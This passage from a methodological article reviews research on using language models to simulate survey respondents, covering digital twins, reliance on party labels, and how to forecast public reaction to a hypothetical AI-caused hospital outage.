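The twins were somewhat better than demographic descriptions at ranking people. The correlation between simulated and human answers (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they line up perfectly) was 0.20 for twins and 0.15 for demographic descriptions. Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic descriptions might yield 3 for both, while twins yield 3 and 5. The twins get the order right, but both methods are one point off on every answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same with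 personality questionnaires. Many models stayed close to what people in general would answer, so a low average error didn't show that a twin resembled its person.

The most important result for a topline is that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues say is about the error expected from polling ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't fix this, because they all share the same model's mistakes.

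As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out, Twin-2K-500 and Park's interviews both required researchers to collect new data, whereas market research firms already hold years of answers from their customers' panels. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing panel, the Dutch LISS panel, which surveys the same people year after year. In one of its two tasks, models used 500 people's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 to predict the same people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023.

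OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no description of the person, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 52.1% with a written summary of the person's earlier answers. The best version also searched those earlier answers for the ones closest in meaning to the new question, and matched 53.1%. The simulated percentages for each question also moved closer to the human ones, with about two-thirds of that improvement coming from the background facts alone.

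The simulated respondents did best on questions where most people agree and on people with common patterns of answers, and worst on subjective questions and people whose answers were unusual. When Jia and colleagues sorted people into clusters with similar answers, the simulated clusters bore almost no relation to the real ones. So it would be hard to use such a panel to find out whether the people who fear AI at work are the same people who fear it in hospitals.

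### Twins built from interviews

An interview lets people say what matters to them, including things that no questionnaire asks about. In Park's study, interviews and survey answers worked equally well on their own but contributed different information. Interviews did better on work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers did better on attitudes. The transcript contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and gave the model something to reason from on another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

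This approach is expensive. Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total, three times Gligorić's figure for a four-week human survey. The cost is easier to justify if the twins will answer many surveys. Shorter interviews would also help, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. Accuracy was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that summaries of survey histories did worse than the full record in the original Twin-2K-500 work, but Peng and colleagues later found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well.

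Park's twins clearly beat demographic descriptions on survey questions, while Peng's barely did. This may be because the information given to Peng's twins was less relevant to the questions. Park's twins were given people's own accounts of their lives and views, or their answers to other General Social Survey questions. Peng's were given mostly personality tests and reasoning puzzles, then asked about hiring algorithms. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro without better results.

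If that is right, twins for the hospital outage should come from people who have already answered questions about AI, hospitals and technology companies.

### Models retrained on survey data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study. Fine-tuning on demographic facts alone gave only 62.2%, so the extra training didn't make up for having so little information about each person.

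But once other people's answers to a question are available, a language model may not be necessary. Decision trees, a standard statistical method, reached 72.6% in the same study, practically level with Claude Opus 5.5. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the January 2024 elections. They had three language models predict each person's answers to 14 questions from the person's demographics and answers to 28 others. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better, reaching 58.3% after training on about 960 of the respondents.

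The models were most accurate on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer, reaching 67% on which party would most improve welfare. They were least accurate on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, at 23% compared with the random forest's 56%. Exact matches are harder on that question's scale of 0 to 10, but the random forest was scored on the same scale. The prompts also included how the population as a whole had answered, which nobody will know for a question about a new incident.

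For the outage, a pollster could fine-tune a model on individual answers to the "too fast" question from September 2026. The model should then estimate September opinion well, but it can't learn from those answers how people react to the outage. Park and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training examples.

### One person at a time, or a whole group at once

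A researcher can ask the model what percentage of a group, such as conservative white women, would choose each answer, instead of simulating group members one at a time. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two approaches on 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided people into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer 20 times as a group member under one approach, and asked it once for the percentages under the other.

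The direct estimate was closer to the human result than simulating 20 individuals in 77.3% of the 1,680 combinations, and it needed one request instead of 20. In many cases, all 20 simulated individuals picked the same answer. The comparison somewhat disadvantages individual simulation, because all 20 individuals had identical descriptions and a real panel would vary them. Simulated individuals sometimes did better when the real group was nearly unanimous.

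Errors in the direct estimates were also more predictable. Gong and colleagues used only the question and the group to explain about half of the variation in error on questions they had set aside, but could not do the same for simulated individuals. A forecaster could therefore learn in advance which direct estimates to trust less, such as those for conservative groups, where errors tended to be larger.

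The better approach also depends on the kind of model. A base model, such as the GPT-3 model Argyle and colleagues used, has only learned to continue text. Companies then train it further (post-training) to make it a helpful assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. The table gives results for the largest pair, Olmo with 32 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of answers that would have to change to match the human result.

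| Method | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate individuals | 27% | 43% |
| Estimate the group's percentages | 22% | 19% |

Giving each of the four options 25% would have produced an error of 27%. Simulating individuals with the post-trained model did much worse than this even split, and the base model only matched it. Base models did better on a second measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Asking Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, for the percentages directly produced the smallest error, 14%.

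This is a problem for commercial panels because the leading companies don't release base versions of their best models. Anyone who uses a leading model to simulate a panel of individuals is therefore using the combination that did worst in this test, though richer descriptions of each person might reduce the error.

A researcher can still show simulated individuals a message, ask follow-up questions and read their reasons, which may suggest arguments that real people will make. For the outage forecast, though, the evidence favors asking a strong post-trained model directly for the percentages among Democrats, Republicans and everyone else, once with the news and once without. A direct request may lead the model to recall a published poll. That is harmless for the September baseline but would spoil a backtest, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on summaries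 of the survey they used.

### Errors to look for in the output

The main faults of simulated panels have been known since 2023, when political scientists gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies. They asked it to rate how warmly each person felt toward parties and social groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages looked reasonable, but the answers varied too little and made the parties look more hostile to each other than they were. The researchers then estimated how traits such as age and education related to these feelings. In 48% of these estimates, the simulated result differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those the relationship was reversed.

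Newer models and more detailed descriptions have not removed these faults. Pew Research Center's September 2026 study used digital twins, and Smith reports especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew also examined "timely and topical" questions separately, and other testers should do the same.

**Simulated answers vary too little.** Peng's twins gave less varied answers than the people they simulated on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Park's study, the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the human spread with demographic descriptions and 87% with interviews and surveys. Part of the gap comes from prediction itself, since a best guess for each person leaves out whatever makes that person unusual. The random forest in the Taiwanese study also kept only 72% of the human spread, while two of the three language models kept about 85%.

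Too little variation in simulated answers can also make an event's effect look larger than it is. Researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the spread of answers, so a panel with 70% of the real spread inflates the effect by a factor of 1.4. Park and colleagues found much greater inflation in five experiments, including one on how perceived intent affects blame. Demographic simulations overstated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations with interviews and surveys by 4.9. The simulations ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but that figure is based on only five experiments. A panel that predicts a 30-point reaction to the outage may be overstating it.

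**Near-unanimous answers.** *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents give some answers almost unanimously. This can hide most or all of a reaction. If 97% of simulated Democrats already answer "too fast" before the outage, compared with 76% of real ones, the simulated share can rise by at most 3 points afterward.

**Exaggerated group differences.** Smith also found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. At those rates, the 22-point party gap on the "too fast" question would become about 44 points with a post-trained model and about 15 with a base model. For differences between countries, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level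 assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using the European Social Survey.

**Simulated respondents can be too favorable toward technology.** Peng's twins accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than the people they simulated and found online targeting less intrusive. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly. A panel with these biases might underestimate how many people think AI is developing too fast, and its members would understand the outage better than most of the public. If the bias toward technology were the same before and after the incident, it wouldn't affect the predicted change in opinion. It would affect that prediction if it also made simulated respondents quicker to forgive the AI agent.

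### Larger models and new versions

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested whether these problems will shrink as models grow. They compared 85 small models with the same design and training text, then 35 larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters. Predictions of answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, improved steadily with scale. Progress was slower for groups that appear less often in English web text, and for a task that used people's answers since 1986 to predict their answers in 2019.

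That last result is discouraging for incident forecasts, which also predict change over time. But it is weak evidence about a two-week reaction, because the survey's rounds were years apart and tracked changes in individual people's lives.

Other comparisons show little benefit from size when models simulate individuals. In Taiwan, a model with 27 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 120 billion, perhaps because it was trained on more Chinese text. Jia and colleagues found only small differences among three recent models. Size helped more with direct estimates in Grief-Albert's test, where larger models had lower error.

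A newer model can also be worse in some respects. Park and colleagues report that the older GPT-4o lost little variation in its answers when given demographic descriptions, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost a good deal. A model can change even if its name stays the same. The political scientists who tested ChatGPT in April 2023 reran the same prompt in July, after an update, and got a different distribution of answers.

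A model update between runs could easily produce a false reaction to an outage. If a forecaster runs the panel in September and again with news of the outage in March, and the company updates the model in between, the difference in responses would combine the effects of the outage and the update. The forecaster should run both versions of the question, with and without the news, on the same model on the same day.

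### What to record

Another person can rerun a panel only if its builder saves the following:

- The model's exact name, version and training cutoff, whether it is a base or post-trained model, and the date of every run. If the license allows, keep a copy of the weights, because companies withdraw old versions.
- All settings, including temperature (which controls how much chance enters each answer), any limit on reasoning, and whether the model could search the web.
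- Where the descriptions came from, when the real people gave their answers, and the weight of each description. If a model summarized an interview or survey history, save the summary and the prompt that produced it.
- The full text of every prompt, with the question, the answer options and their order. Models can favor an option because of its position, so it is worth rotating the order and recording each rotation.
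- Any poll results or population percentages in the prompt, as in the Taiwanese test.
- How the answers became percentages. A panel might use one draw per respondent, the model's probabilities, a direct estimate, or free text that a second model sorts into categories. The record should also cover refusals and invalid answers.
- Every raw answer, including those from prompts that the builder tried and dropped. Small changes in wording can move the result, and a reader needs to know whether the published version was the first attempt or the twentieth.
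- Results from the same model without any descriptions, and from at least one repeat of the full run. The former shows how much the descriptions contributed, and the latter how much of a 6-point shift could be chance.

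## Old party lines applied to new issues

The simulated pharmacy technician from Ohio in the first example usually votes Republican. Suppose a researcher asks her whether hospitals should need a federal license before they let an AI agent manage their software. Her job may be relevant, but the model's training data contains very little by pharmacy technicians about licensing AI and a huge amount by and about Republicans who oppose federal regulation of business. The model will therefore most likely answer "no", based almost entirely on her party.

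Age, race, gender and education reveal little about a person's view of a new technical question, so party and ideology (how liberal or conservative someone is) are often the only entries in a simulated respondent's description with a strong link to political text. That text probably makes the model rely on them even more, because people who follow politics closely write most of it, and they are more likely than others to agree with their party on everything.

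### The Ukraine question

The war in Ukraine was an early test of what happens when an old party line no longer fits. *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's answers with those people gave in the Cooperative Election Study in fall 2022. The training text for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, ended in September 2021.

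The researchers described people by five levels of ideology, four age ranges, two genders and whether they were white, which makes 80 combinations. They collected 100 answers per combination for each of seven questions, or 56,000 in all, for about $18. In each prompt, they asked the model to give the person's position as a number and then write a one-paragraph letter to the editor from that person's point of view.

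On the six questions about familiar issues, the panel's averages for the five ideological groups correlated well with the human averages. The correlation was 0.98 for a total ban on abortion and 0.97 for approval of the Supreme Court. It was lowest, at 0.67, for letting states import prescription drugs.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each compares only five pairs of averages. If human answers rise steadily from very liberal to very conservative, any panel whose answers also rise will score high, even if the amounts are wrong. On how safe the police make people feel, the correlation was 0.93, but the simulated averages were off by 38%. On background checks for young gun buyers, human answers changed gradually across the ideological range, while the simulated answers jumped between liberals and conservatives. The model also missed the largest age differences.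 Older people feel much safer around the police, and younger people are less keen on producing more fossil fuel.

The seventh question was about US involvement in Ukraine. Russia invaded in February 2022, five months after the model's training cutoff. The researchers put the year of the invasion into the question but gave the model no other information about it. Human respondents supported involvement almost uniformly, with little difference between liberals and conservatives. The simulated panel showed much less support and a wide spread of views, and its "very liberal" members opposed involvement. In one letter, a simulated young liberal man argued that the United States should not police the world and had problems to solve at home. Many liberals had said much the same about the invasion of Iraq. The model had no information about a Democratic president championing Ukraine or the reports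 of war crimes that followed the invasion.

*Using AI for Political Polling*, a 2024 essay by Schneier, Sanders and two colleagues on Schneier on Security, recalls that the simulated liberals opposed intervention while the simulated conservatives supported it, and calls this exactly wrong. That overstates the error a little, because the panel produced an ideological gap that was almost absent from the human answers, rather than reversing a real one. The essay attributes the error to the training cutoff and proposes giving each simulated respondent the news that a similar person would see.

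One weakness of the comparison is that the human respondents appear to have chosen from a list of statements, while the model had to agree or disagree with the statement that the country should stay out. The researchers counted everyone who did not pick that statement as strongly disagreeing with it, so a person with no opinion would count as a supporter of involvement. This may explain part of the difference in overall support, but it is less likely to explain the opposition among simulated liberals in particular.

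### Newer models rely on party too

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later models still rely on party. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft from January by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), tested models of many sizes on 30 policy questions from the 2021 edition of the same survey. The researchers chose that year so that every model's training text would cover it, which means that none of the issues was new to the models. The simulated answers depended heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that the models drew accurately on anything else in the descriptions.

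For GPT-3.5, the topline missed by an average of 10 points per question. The average error was 18 points among Democrats, 17 among independents and 30 among Republicans. The topline was more accurate than the result for any of these groups because their errors went in different directions and partly cancelled. Someone who checks only the topline will therefore overestimate how accurately the panel represents each group's views. Every model in the comparison had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-3.5 also had trouble with people who don't fit the usual picture of their party. Among 121 Black Republicans, it correctly predicted the majority's side on only half of the questions, compared with 80% for Republicans as a whole.

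A second symptom appears when researchers compare one simulated person's answers across issues. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three recent models with people in three US surveys. It starts from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and that consistent ideology is mostly found among the politically engaged. Someone who wants strict climate rules, for example, may or may not want more money for veterans' health care. In the simulated panels, opinions on unrelated issues like these were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

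The ratios for party are so large partly because the variation that party explains grows with the square of the party gap. On AP-NORC's "too fast" question, the gap was 22 points, so party explains about 5% of the variation in answers if the two parties are the same size. If a panel doubled the gap but kept the same average, party would explain about 21%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the most extreme results on every measure. It answered all the questions for each simulated person in a single request, which may have made its answers more consistent. But the result gives no reason to expect better models to solve the problem by themselves.

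Making the answers more random weakens the correlations but can also make simulated respondents less consistent than real people. In one of the three surveys, people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and about 8% of their answers changed sides. With one model, 15% to 18% of answers changed sides in the versions of the panel that added variety. If a forecaster ran such a panel before and after the hospital outage, many simulated respondents would change their minds by chance.

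Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated respondent lasting individual traits, including interest in politics, personal values, and positions such as being "noticeably more liberal" on bank regulation than most people with similar politics. Respondents with less interest in politics depart from their party more often. The researchers then make each respondent's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match human results for the whole population and for each party. On one survey, this reduced the correlation between unrelated opinions to 1.1 times the human level, while the answers stayed about as stable as real people's. The gains with GPT-6.1 Sol were only partial.

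The method assigns the peculiarities at random and defines them relative to where the party already stands. A panel built this way would include Republicans who disagree with each other about AI, as it should, but it could not be used to predict a change in the position of Republicans as a group, which is a serious gap for an incident forecast. The adjustment also requires a human poll by party on the same question, and none is available in the first days after the outage.

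### When party is the right guide

Relying on party is more justified than these errors suggest. Political leanings are stable, as the 8% figure shows, and a person's reaction to an event usually starts from them. Sanders and colleagues point out that few policy questions divide Americans greatly for reasons other than party or ideology. A method that gets the partisan pattern right therefore captures most of the differences in opinion.

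Many events also divide people along existing lines. On January 24, 2026, Border Patrol agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. About three weeks later, Marquette Law School (2026) asked registered voters in Wisconsin whether the shooting was justified, and 72% of Republicans said it was, compared with 2% of Democrats. In the same poll, 87% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats approved of how Immigration and Customs Enforcement was doing its job. A model with data on each party's views of immigration enforcement, but none on the shooting, could have forecast the reaction quite well. Opinion on the federal shutdown of October 2025 was also split by party. Marquette Law School (2025) found that 71% of Republicans blamed the Democrats and 82% of Democrats blamed the Republicans. A forecaster would expect both results from Renn's explanation of the nuclear polls, that committed people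 dismiss news that doesn't suit them.

The pollsters also asked whether Pretti, who had a permit for the gun he had been carrying, had a constitutional right to have it at a protest. A large majority of Democrats said he did, but only a small majority of Republicans, who are usually the stronger defenders of gun rights, agreed. Party still predicted the answers, but in the opposite direction from the usual one on guns, presumably because people were thinking about the immigration agents.

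So a forecaster who uses party affiliation to predict reactions has to know which of the party's positions an event will bring to mind. For Pretti's gun, two established positions supported opposite reactions. The hospital outage could make people think of AI, federal regulation, corporate cost-cutting or the price of health care, and the split between Republicans and Democrats varies across these issues.

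### The party structure of opinion on AI

There is no settled party line on AI yet. Alberto's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* compiles the polls behind every row of this table except the last, which comes from AP-NORC.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2025) | 50% | 51% |
| AI programs should have to pass a government test (University of Maryland, August 2025) | 84% | 81% |
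| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew, 2025) | 54% | 36% |
| Ban AI data centers near my community (Morning Consult, November 2025) | 47% | 41% |
| Strongly oppose a local AI data center (Gallup, 2026) | 39% | 56% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Politico, May 2026; Trump and Harris voters) | 42% | 49% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 54% | 76% |

People in both parties are concerned about AI, as Alberto argues, but which party is more concerned varies between surveys, and some of the gaps may be changing. Pew found Republicans consistently more concerned than Democrats from 2021 to 2024, and the difference had disappeared by 2025. On AP-NORC's question in 2026, Democrats were considerably more concerned. The questions differ too much to establish a trend, but a model whose training text about AI comes mostly from before 2025 may have learned that Republicans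 are more worried. Alberto attributes the gap in trust to a Republican holding the White House. If that is right, the gap could reverse after an election.

If a simulated panel makes the same error about AI that GPT-3.5 made about Ukraine, it will show a partisan divide on questions where people mostly agree. It could portray Republicans as relaxed about AI because they dislike regulation, or as hostile to it because they distrust large technology companies.

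### Wisconsin's data centers

The best record of a party line forming on an AI issue comes from Wisconsin, where Marquette Law School has polled voters five times about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) lists the percentage of registered voters in each poll who think the costs of large data centers outweigh the benefits.

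| Poll | All | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% | 3 |
| February 2026 | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% | 30 |
| March 2026 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% | 15 |
| July 2026 | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% | 21 |
| August 2026 | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% | 30 |

In October, Democrats and Republicans agreed almost exactly. The poll's director, Charles Franklin, linked this to the issue being new and to candidates not having campaigned on it (Washington Examiner, *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit*, 2025). Four months later, opposition had risen 29 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans. Overall opposition rose 15 points, about 12 of which came from Democrats when each party is weighted by its share of the sample. Franklin called the shift "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in the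 poll's 14 years (Marquette Law School, summer 2026).

The October figures are uncertain because only half of that month's sample, 423 people, answered the question. They included about 180 Democrats and 55 independents. By a rough calculation, the rise among Democrats has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is certainly real. The 21-point rise among independents has a margin of error of about the same size. Republican opinion looks flat, but the data are also consistent with a 10-point increase.

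The question's wording also changed. The October version included the fact that Microsoft had dropped a planned data center after local opposition, and later versions left this out. The change could have moved answers somewhat, but it would explain the new party gap only if it had a very large effect on Democrats and almost none on Republicans.

The partisan split varied in later polls. Between February and March, the overall result barely changed, but opposition rose 7 points among Republicans and fell 8 among Democrats, which halved the gap. Some of this shift may be sampling error. By July, two-thirds of Republicans were opposed too, and The Daily Reporter (2026) observed that politicians of both parties were repeating the criticisms. A national Marquette survey in April also found majorities against data centers in every party group, according to Wisconsin Public Radio (2026). By August,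 53% of Wisconsin Republicans and 83% of Democrats favored banning new construction for at least a year.

A panel that treated data centers as an environmental issue and gave Democrats and Republicans their usual positions would have predicted a wide party gap in October, when there was none. It would have looked accurate in February, but by March its gap would have been about twice the real one. A panel that had learned from the October poll that the parties agreed would have been right in October and 27 points off on the party gap in February. The familiar division did eventually appear, which is a fair argument for using party. But neither panel could have predicted from text written before October when it would appear, and a forecast of opinion two weeks after an incident depends on that timing.

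In Wisconsin in February, 79% of voters who thought AI was developing too quickly said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, compared with 45% of voters who thought the pace was about right or too slow. That 34-point difference was slightly larger than the party gap. When asked to choose the two most important costs, 45% picked the statement that AI is not something we should develop, second only to water use at 52%. How much people had heard about data centers made little difference to their overall verdict. Builders who know what each person thought of AI before an incident should therefore include it in the description, so that the model's predictions don't rest on party alone.

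### Removing and swapping party

A forecaster can measure how much a panel depends on party by running it three times, each time with and without news of the incident. The first run uses the original descriptions. The second leaves out party, ideology and past votes. The third swaps the Democratic and Republican labels, changes ideology and past votes to match, and keeps the rest of each description the same.

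For respondent *i*, let *s* be the predicted shift, meaning the answer with the news minus the answer without it. The effect of the party label on the shift is then

$$\text{label effect} = \sum_i w_i \,\big[s_i(\text{Democrat}) - s_i(\text{Republican})\big]$$

where the weights *w* cover the members of the two parties and add up to 1. Here is an invented result for the hospital outage, with people grouped by the party in their original description.

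| Version | Shift among Democrats | Shift among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | +9 | +1 |
| Party removed | +5 | +5 |
| Party swapped | +2 | +8 |

The original panel forecasts that Democrats will react more strongly than Republicans, by 8 points. Giving a Democrat the Republican label lowers the predicted shift from 9 points to 2, and giving a Republican the Democratic label raises it from 1 to 8. The label, which is only a few words in the prompt, therefore accounts for 7 of the 8 points, while age, job, religion and everything else account for the remaining 1.

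Real people's answers depend on party, so some dependence in the panel's answers is not an error. The forecaster can judge whether the panel depends on party too much by comparing it with the last human poll before the incident. If party explains 5% of the variation in AP-NORC's answers and 20% of the variation in the panel's answers to the same question, the forecaster has good reason to distrust the panel's party gaps and should shrink them. This comparison shows how much of the forecast would fail if the old party line didn't hold after the outage, but not whether it will hold.

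A forecast that is wrong about which party reacts more usually still gets the topline about right. In the invented table that broke the national shift into pieces, the topline rose 3.6 points, and it would rise by the same amount if Democrats and Republicans swapped reactions, because the parties are nearly the same size. But the party gap on the "too fast" question would narrow from 22 points to about 19 instead of widening to about 25. A forecaster who is unsure which party will react more can therefore still publish a topline, but should give the gap a range that covers both results. The topline can still be wrong if both parties move further than the panel predicts, as Wisconsin's did between October and July.

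Some details can spoil the check:

- A description without party can still give it away. A model may infer a person's politics from race, religion, home state or favorite news channel, so the second run shows the least that party could matter.
- The order of the description matters. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts about 200 people 100 times without changing a word, GPT-3.5's estimates of support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points, depending on the question. The party label should stay in the same place in every run, and a few shuffled runs will show how large a difference chance can produce.
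- Swapping creates unusual people, such as a Republican who belongs to a teachers' union and marches for abortion rights. Models have read little about them. With digital twins the problem is worse, because dozens of earlier survey answers will contradict the new label, so for twins it is better to remove party than to swap it.
- The version without party is for diagnosis only. Shor and colleagues note that the 2023 tests of ChatGPT on election-survey participants gave worse results when the descriptions omitted party and ideology.

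## Telling the panel about the incident

Every comparison between answers with and without the news depends on how someone wrote the news. A model whose training data ended before the hospital outage knows only what the vignette contains, so whoever writes those few sentences decides what the whole simulated public has heard. For the outage, the text might read:

> On Tuesday, an AI agent that manages software for a Midwestern hospital company locked staff at 14 hospitals out of patient records. They regained access on Thursday. In the meantime, ambulances went to other hospitals and surgeons postponed operations. The company does not yet know whether the outage harmed any patients.

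AP-NORC's question about the pace of AI development follows, with its three answers. In the run without the news, simulated respondents should read something dull of about the same length, so that the comparison doesn't include the effect of reading any text. Pfänder's *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for an experiment on trust in climate scientists, has a human control group read about neckties, the rules of baseball or types of dance. Using three texts makes it less likely that a quirk of one will affect the result.

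### Writing several versions

Even the word "agent" is a choice, since news outlets may write "AI", "software" or "computer failure" instead. People who hear of a computer failure may never connect it with the pace of AI development. The vignette should contain what an ordinary reader would have learned by the time of the forecast, which is usually less than the forecaster knows.

The first accounts will also conflict. The hospital company might blame a faulty product, the product's developer might blame the way the company set it up, and nurses might describe an AI that nobody was supervising. A vignette that repeats only one of these accounts has already told the panel whom to blame. (Elite cues from politicians need a separate forecast.)

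Early news reports often leave the cause open, so a vignette that states the cause gives simulated respondents a certainty that real people lack. That certainty can affect their answers. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about a recent attack. The conversations raised trust in the official explanation of Charlie Kirk's assassination but not of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, perhaps because there was no clear official explanation of the attempt at the time of the study.

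It is also unclear on the first day whether the outage killed a patient. The framing can vary too, since readers may see a different kind of event depending on what the account emphasizes. The same facts can illustrate an AI out of control, a company that cut costs too far, or a hospital system with no backup plan.

One vignette can't get all of this right, so the forecaster should write several and report every result. The figures in this table are invented.

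| Version of the vignette | Panel's shift toward "too fast" |
|---|---|
| Main version, as above | +20 |
| Cause still under investigation | +14 |
| "Computer failure", with no mention of AI | +6 |
| Company had dismissed the staff who supervised the agent | +10 |
| One patient died | +24 |
| Twelve patients died | +30 |

Three causes, three death tolls and three frames make 27 versions of the vignette, which is affordable at the prices Sanders and colleagues paid. The forecaster should decide how likely each version is before looking at the answers, to avoid settling on the one whose result looks most plausible. Cummins (2025) showed in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that a few defensible choices can dramatically change how well simulated answers match human ones. Every version shares the same model's mistakes, so the spread between versions is not a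 margin of error.

A useful check is to give the panel another version of the incident, in which the AI agent noticed an attack by hackers and kept all 14 hospitals running. If the panel's answers still shift 20 points toward "too fast", they depend mostly on the words "AI" and "hospital" and little on what happened.

### Predicted and actual effects of messages

Experimenters call the shift between the two runs a treatment effect, and researchers have compared many simulated treatment effects with real ones. The best-known comparison, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), used 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated people who had read each experiment's materials, and the researchers subtracted the average simulated answer in one condition from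 the average in another, as an incident forecaster would.

The predictions ranked the effects well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, so the accuracy didn't come simply from memorized results.

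However, the predicted effects were too large, about twice the real ones according to Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology. A forecaster can correct for this by multiplying the prediction by a calibration slope, the number of points people actually move for each point the panel predicts. If the slope is 0.5, for example, the forecaster halves the prediction.

A reanalysis of the same archive allows a more exact estimate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, used 156 comparisons for which the original experimenters had stated a hypothesis, and found a correlation of 0.81. They also measured skill, the fraction by which a forecast reduces squared error compared with predicting that no message has any effect. GPT-4's raw predictions had a skill of only 0.10. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions for each experiment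 using a slope estimated from the others, skill rose to 0.66. If *b* is the slope that minimizes squared error, the two skills are related by

$$\frac{\text{skill before rescaling}}{\text{skill after rescaling}} = \frac{2b-1}{b^2}$$

Setting the left side to 0.10/0.66 gives *b* ≈ 0.52, which agrees with Bickley's figure. Without the correction, a model that ranked messages very well was barely more useful than assuming that messages have no effect.

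That assumption is the experimental counterpart of the no-change baseline, and it is hard to beat because most messages have small effects. Shao and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 came convincingly within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result. It did so in 58 of the 156 comparisons, but a simulation with the same amount of noise and no reaction to the messages would be expected to do so in about 61. In 42 of the 58, a forecast of zero met the same standard. The other 16 are the evidence that GPT-4 was reacting sensibly, since chance would have produced fewer than two cases where GPT-4 met the standard and a forecast of zero did not. If a company advertises that its panel usually lands close to the real effect, a buyer should therefore ask how often a forecast of zero would be equally close.

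### A realistic panel can still get the shift wrong

Reproducing September's 64% may not be good evidence that a panel can predict a shift. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this inference on a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, with and without 11 kinds of message.

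The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as those of two standard regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. Their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the error on individual answers was only weakly correlated with the error on effects (0.10). The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to human data, and the models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and are now old.

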